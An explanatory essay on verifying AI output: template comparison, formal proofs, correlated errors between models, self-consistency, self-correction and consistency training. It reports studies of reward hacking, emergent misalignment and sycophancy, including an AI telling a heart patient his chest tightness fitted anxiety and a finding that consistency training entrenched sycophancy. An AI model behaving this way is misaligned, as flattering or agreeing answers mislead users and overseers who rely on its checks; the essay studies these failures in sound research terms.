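Comparing each part with a single template takes only *n* comparisons, or 20 minutes for 20 parts at a minute each. If the template covers everything that matters, the parts don't need to be compared with each other, because two parts that match the template also match each other. The template can be the rule itself or, for a reader who doesn't know the rule, the form that most parts share. Using the first part as the template is risky. If it contains the only error, none of the other 19 will match it, but that pattern is easy to notice.

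Most of the human effort goes into judging the differences. In the study by Juergens and colleagues, the software took one to two minutes on a laptop to search each system, which had between about 200,000 and 500,000 lines of code. People then made around 1,800 assessments of the groups it found. Similarly, if a comparison of 20 parts flags three, someone will need to check each of the three against the rule, and some of the differences will be legitimate.

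### Compared with a full check

Formal verification provides much stronger assurance. Someone states a property in a precise language, and a person or model writes a proof that a program always has that property. A small, trusted program called a proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof. Engler and colleagues wrote in 2001 that the method was so difficult and expensive that developers rarely used it for software.

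Language models have reduced the effort that such proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, which is work that used to take experts years. The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by running it on large numbers of generated inputs. A proof covers all inputs up to a stated size, while these tests cover only the inputs they run.

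These proofs are very long, totaling 180 million lines according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives a size of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction, and an input limit of 64 megabytes. Trying to prove the code correct also exposed hundreds of errors that earlier tests had missed.

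Mathematical proofs expand in a similar way. The first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, from 1995, ran to 129 pages. The computer-checkable version, which Claude wrote in 11 days, has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

A proof checker lets people trust a proof without reading every line. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, a blog post about the future of formal verification, argues that writing proofs suits language models because nonsense does no harm, since the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Comparing parts of an output has no such safeguard, because a part that matches the others may still be wrong, and a person has to decide whether a part that differs is an error.

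However, a proof covers only the stated property. A program proven never to crash can still calculate the wrong figure, and no proof about the formula would show that the prevalence in programme 3 is 2%.

The health authority can check its report without a formal proof by putting Bayes' rule into a spreadsheet and recalculating all three answers in a few minutes. This fully checks the arithmetic with less effort than comparing the answers with each other, and it would also catch an error that all three shared.

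Recalculating requires a rule that somebody can write as a formula. A teacher who has a model mark twenty essays against a scheme that rewards "a clear line of argument" has no such formula. Marking all twenty again would be a full check but would take as long as marking them without the model. The teacher can still compare the comments on that criterion and look for an essay that lost marks for something the model accepted in the others.

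## Does agreement between the parts mean they are right?

Two parts that agree are probably both right if they tend to go wrong separately, but their agreement is much weaker evidence if they tend to go wrong together. If the screening report had given each test's sensitivity as its answer (90%, 80% and 95%), all three answers would have followed the same pattern and been wrong.

### How many errors can a comparison expose?

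Suppose each of two parts is wrong with probability *q*, and let *r* be the correlation between their errors. Then *r* is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the parts are always right or wrong together.

Score each part 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each score then has an average of *q* and a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both parts are wrong minus *q*², and the correlation is the covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives:

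chance that both are wrong = *q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*)

Dividing by *q* gives the chance that one part is wrong when the other is, which is *q* + *r*(1 − *q*). A comparison exposes an error when the other part is right, so:

share of errors exposed = 1 − *q* − *r*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for two models that judge the same claims. The table shows the results when each part has a 10% chance of being wrong.

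| Correlation *r* | Both parts wrong | Errors exposed | Agreeing pairs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% | 5.2% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% |

Before comparing the parts, a reader should expect any one of them to be wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, agreement lowers that chance to 1.2%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, agreement lowers it only to 8.5%, so the reader learns little from it.

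The formula assumes that the reader notices every difference between a right part and a wrong one, and that two wrong parts look alike. Readers who miss some differences will find fewer errors than the formula predicts, but careful readers may find more because two parts can be wrong in visibly different ways.

The correlation between errors is near 0 if they are random slips and near 1 if they come from a mistaken belief about the rule. The puzzle experiments of Mondorf and colleagues allow a rough estimate for one rule applied to several cases. The Beta distribution that fits their results (*a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.55) implies a correlation of 1 ÷ (*a* + *b* + 1), or 0.4. The model got 36.5% of the grids wrong, so checking one application against another would expose about 38% of the errors (0.635 × 0.6). These applications were separate queries, and the correlation may be higher within one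 text, since Amit and colleagues found that early errors make later ones more likely.

### Do repeated answers agree because they are right?

Most research on agreement compares several answers to the same question. In 2023, Wang and colleagues showed that asking a model a question many times and taking the most common answer improves accuracy, a method they called self-consistency. Developers have since begun to use the share of matching answers to judge how far to trust the result.

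In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested whether agreement between answers is a sign that they are correct, using 265,000 answers that students on a graduate course collected from three GPT-4.1 models. Each model answered each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam with four options per question, and AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

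The majority answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, but the correlation was weak, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. One likely reason for the difference is that two wrong answers picked at random match a third of the time on GPQA, where each question has three wrong options, but almost never on AIME, where each has 999. By the same reasoning, two calculations that both give 29.6% support each other far more than two verdicts of "pass" do.

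GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers but benefited least from that consistency. On 77% of the GPQA results, at least 80% of its answers matched, yet 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate overall. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried the question.

Some of this agreement had nothing to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in every ordering for only 56% of the questions. A few GPQA questions also appear to have a wrong answer key, which makes the models look worse than they are.

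A check on newer Claude models found a similar pattern. Opus 4.7's answers were more consistent than Sonnet 4.6's, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet. The check used only 48 questions with ten answers each, so these figures are uncertain. The best models of late 2026 would get far fewer of these questions wrong, but the results give no reason to expect their remaining errors to vary more between attempts.

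The link between consistency and correctness also depends on how hard the task is. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs by four AI agents and found that, overall, agents were right more often on tasks they handled the same way each time. On hard tasks, three of the four agents showed the opposite pattern. Of the 61 cases where an agent handled a hard task consistently, 52 were marked wrong. Difficulty probably explains part of the overall link, since easy tasks produce answers that are both consistent and right.

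### Agreement as a test for invented facts

SelfCheckGPT, also from 2023, applies the idea to longer texts. It generates new versions of a text and flags statements where they disagree, because a model that has invented a fact tends to invent a different one next time. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the best version of the method did well on biographies but scored between 0.54 and 0.86 on sets of factual questions. The lower scores may reflect little skill, because guessing also scores well on their measure when many answers are wrong.

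Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in the same year, measures how widely the answers are spread. Software groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "the French capital" count as one answer, and calculates:

entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

Here *p*₁ is the share of answers in the first group, *p*₂ the share in the second, and so on. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, while an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. High entropy is a sign that the model may be guessing.

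The warning can disappear when developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored 0.78 at separating right from wrong answers on base models, but only 0.51 on instruction-tuned ones. Guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers sampled ten new answers for each confident error, the same invented name came back for 68.4% of the errors. Most people use instruction-tuned models, so for this type of question, a stable answer would give them very little evidence that it is right.

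The evidence from forecasting is more encouraging. In tests by Paleka and colleagues, the more consistent forecasters were usually also more accurate. But a forecaster can pass some consistency checks without knowing anything, for example by answering 50% to every question, so that the probabilities of an event and its opposite always add up to 100%. Consistency is therefore a useful sign of skill when it comes from working out the forecasts well, but not when it comes from a rule like this.

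### Twelve tests of whether a model agrees with itself

Mancoridis and Hitzig report that, in a medical setting, the models that agreed most with their own work also repeated the most mistakes. They call this the consistency dilemma.

The study measured how often a model, in a second query, agreed that its own output had the property it was told to produce. This rate is called generator-evaluator consistency. The data cover ten models, 491 concepts and 3,951 tests of twelve kinds. The questions came from two general reasoning benchmarks and three benchmarks on medicine, finance and professional work. For each question, the model first named the concept that the question depends on. Tests based on multiple-choice questions counted only if the model had answered the original question correctly.

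Guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, so the researchers rescaled the results:

score = (observed agreement − agreement from guessing) ÷ (1 − agreement from guessing)

A model that guesses scores 0, and a model whose answers always agree with each other scores 1. The table shows the averages for the medical part of the study.

| What the model had to write | Second response that counts as agreement | Average score |
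|---|---|---|
| A question whose answer is "none of the above" | Choosing that option | 0.47 |
| A question whose answer is one option earlier than before | Choosing that option | 0.61 |
| A right answer with right reasoning | Yes | 0.78 |
| A right answer with wrong reasoning | Yes | 0.72 |
| A wrong answer with wrong reasoning | Yes | 0.70 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | Yes | −0.11 |
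| A valid example of a concept | Yes | 0.94 |
| An invalid example | Yes | 0.71 |
| An example with a list of attributes it has | Yes | 0.71 |
| An example with at least one attribute it lacks | Yes | 0.91 |
| A list of valid examples | Yes | 0.71 |
| A list of properties the concept has | Yes | 0.78 |

The researchers then compared these scores with MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that AI systems had made in conversations with patients. In one conversation, a man with heart disease reported chest tightness and asked whether it was anxiety. The AI system said that his symptoms fitted anxiety and only later advised him on when to seek emergency care. For each of 49 medical concepts, the researchers calculated the share of related mistakes that each model repeated. A mistake that involved three concepts counted as a third of a mistake for each.

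They related the share of repeated mistakes to self-consistency and to accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam:

log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁ × exam accuracy + β₂ × self-consistency

The estimate of β₂, the coefficient on self-consistency, was 1.116. A model that scored 0.1 higher on self-consistency had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (e^0.1116 = 1.118), which would turn a 50% chance into about 53%. After allowing for correlation between results for the same model and between results for the same concept, the p-value was 0.036, meaning that a link this strong would be unlikely if self-consistency and repeated mistakes were unrelated.

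### How solid is the consistency dilemma?

The link between consistency and repeated mistakes holds between models but not within them. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model only with itself, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). For instance, knowing that a model is unusually consistent about seizures does not help predict whether it will repeat mistakes about them.

A link may still exist within a model. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, and each score for a model and a concept is noisy because it averages only about a dozen yes-or-no results. But a health authority that has already chosen its model can't use the finding to decide which parts of a report to check.

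Any link found by comparing models also rests on very few of them. One appendix lists ten models in the medical analysis, but in another the researchers report dropping Gemini 3 because Google had withdrawn access to it. The analysis has 440 model-concept pairs, and nine models with 49 concepts each would make 441, so there were more likely nine models. With so few, any other trait that differs between the models could produce the pattern, and the usual statistical adjustment for related results tends to be too small.

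The result depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasoning. Without it, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.236. Mancoridis and Hitzig note that many of the medical mistakes are also omissions, such as a missing warning, but a model that recognises gaps in its reasoning should leave out fewer warnings, not more.

A possible explanation is that some models are bad at giving incomplete answers on purpose. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 had to give an incomplete justification for a diagnosis, and it listed the patient's age, injury, symptoms and the likely damage to the bone. It then denied that the reasoning was incomplete. This counts as inconsistency on the test, although the denial may have been correct. A model that is thorough even when told not to be would score badly on this test, but it might also include the warnings patients need.

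A habit of saying yes could also contribute. "Yes" counts as agreement in ten of the twelve tests, so a model that always said yes would average about 0.83. Such a model might also go along with a patient who suggests that his chest tightness is anxiety. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model in the study, confirmed every time that its deliberately wrong reasoning was wrong, while GPT-5 did so only 47% of the time. GPT-4o seems unlikely to be so much better at spotting faulty reasoning, so its result may partly reflect a habit of saying yes. The habit can't be universal, because the models answered "no" more often than "yes" to the question about incomplete reasoning. The researchers acknowledge the problem, and rewording half of the questions so that "no" signals agreement would help settle how much the habit contributes.

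The evidence gives reason to doubt that a model chosen for its self-consistency will make fewer mistakes, but it is too limited to show that consistent models are more dangerous.

### Would a different model catch the error?

A second model asked to check the report often fails on the same cases as the first. Goel and colleagues (2025), cited by Gorbett and colleagues, found that different models' errors are substantially correlated, and that the correlation grows as models become more capable.

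*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in collections of up to 349 models. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company had said the models were related. Flawed answer keys can inflate these figures, because when the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake.

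Shared errors also limit the value of a majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but someone without the answers could not have known which model was right.

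Gorbett and colleagues tested how much a checker from another company helps with this problem. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true. For part of the study, they read the models' verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. When two probes judged the same claims, their disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

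In the fairest comparison, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.30. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and stayed at 8.4% with another. The formula for two wrong parts shows why the gain is so small. At an error rate of 21%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.30 cuts the chance that both are wrong from 10.4% to 9.4%. Halving the error rate at a correlation of 0.36 would cut it to 4.5%, so a more accurate checker helps more than one that is merely different.

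### Can a model correct its own work?

Asking the model to check its own answer is simpler than bringing in a second model. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. Mancoridis and Hitzig describe the later evidence on self-correction as mixed.

Their own tests suggest that a model can often recognise a flaw when the question names it. The models were asked whether an answer they had written combined an incorrect choice with incorrect reasoning, and they answered yes 90% of the time. For a correct choice with incorrect reasoning, they answered yes 79% of the time. These rates probably overstate how well the models recognise flaws, because the model had put the flaw there on purpose, the question described it, and "yes" was the expected response.

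A reader who doesn't know about an error can't point it out to the model. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models are much worse at correcting errors that no one has pointed out. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, models repaired only 27% of the altered steps. Models that Wu and colleagues trained to catch mistakes often repeated a mistake right after catching it.

When the same model reviews its answer, the review and the answer are also two parts being compared, so the formula for exposed errors applies. The review can reveal a chance error, but if the model consistently mistakes sensitivity for the answer to the question, it will accept the 95% again, even in a new query.

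### What happens if developers train for consistency?

If inconsistency is a fault, developers could train models to avoid it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that they should. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it never penalises a model for treating two similar cases differently. They propose adding a term that scores related answers together:

training goal = score for individual answers + λ × score for consistency between answers

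The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. Scoring consistency is appealing because a developer can often do it without knowing the right answers. Pres and colleagues warn that consistency alone is a bad goal, because a model can avoid contradicting itself by giving cautious, empty answers. They therefore want to keep the score for individual answers. They leave open how much ability a model would lose on tasks that call for flexibility.

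Whether such training removes errors or makes them uniform depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose a model applies a rule correctly 70% of the time to one type of case and 30% of the time to another, and its wrong answers all match. Training it to give the majority answer from three attempts raises its accuracy to 78.4% on the first type and lowers it to 21.6% on the second. After many rounds of this training, it is always right on the first type and always wrong on the second.

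If both types are equally common, the model's overall accuracy is 50% before and after. But two answers to the same question differed 42% of the time before (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) and never differ after. A reader who relied on repeated answers to find errors would conclude that the model no longer made any.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, looked for an effect of this kind in behaviour. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they gave open-weight models one of four faults on purpose and then applied seven methods of consistency training. The faults were:

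- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
- emergent misalignment, or broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad examples
- reliance on an irrelevant cue in restaurant reviews
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a sum

Five of the methods train a model on answers it generated itself and, in most cases, also selected or revised. Another, activation consistency training, makes the model's internal activity similar whether or not a question includes a misleading addition.

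| Fault | Runs in which the fault became rarer (all seven methods) | Average change with activation training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Irrelevant cue | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points |

Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how stable each fault is. Reward hacking took many forms, so pressure to be consistent tended to remove it. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of praise and agreement, which the same pressure reinforced.

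That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Training a model on single answers of its own, without any selection, made reward hacking rarer in 70% of runs, so consistency may not be the cause. That simpler training did not increase sycophancy, however, which suggests that the increase comes from selecting or refining answers. The faults were also artificial. In instruction-tuned Llama models, the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero. The experiment measured misbehaviour, and errors in applying a rule such as Bayes' may not respond in the same way.

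A result from Gorbett and colleagues is more directly about factual errors. They gave their models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If a model accepts both, even someone who can't do arithmetic can see that it has made a mistake. But if it accepts only the second, its answers are consistent and that person can't detect the error from them.

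The researchers took the false claims that two models had both accepted and counted how often both had also accepted the true counterpart, a contradiction that reveals the error. When the probes were trained on one claim from each pair, contradictions revealed between 20% and 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Training the probes on both claims, which pushes them towards consistent answers, made the errors harder to detect and lowered the range to between 5% and 77%. The probes were simple classifiers, not whole language models, but the results show in a factual task what the 70% and 30% example shows in theory.

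### What a checker independent of the model adds

A checker that is much more accurate than the model exposes most of its errors, even if the two tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the model is wrong with probability *q* and the checker with probability *p*. They can't both be wrong more often than the checker is wrong, so:

share of the model's errors exposed ≥ 1 − *p* ÷ *q*

If the model is wrong 10% of the time and the checker is wrong 1% of the time, the checker exposes at least 90% of the model's errors, however correlated their errors are. A checker that is also wrong 10% of the time might expose none of them.

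Gorbett and colleagues tried to pick out the false claims that two models had both accepted. A detector trained specifically on these shared errors did worse than probes that had only learned to tell true claims from false ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that reliability has to come from better models or outside sources, not from consensus.

The most accurate way to check the screening report is with a spreadsheet that applies Bayes' rule, but the check is independent of the model only if the spreadsheet's inputs are too. Suppose the true prevalence in programme 3 is 0.2% and the model misread it as 2%. A spreadsheet that took its figures from the report would give 27.9% instead of the correct 3.7%. To catch that error, the authority has to take the prevalence from its own records.
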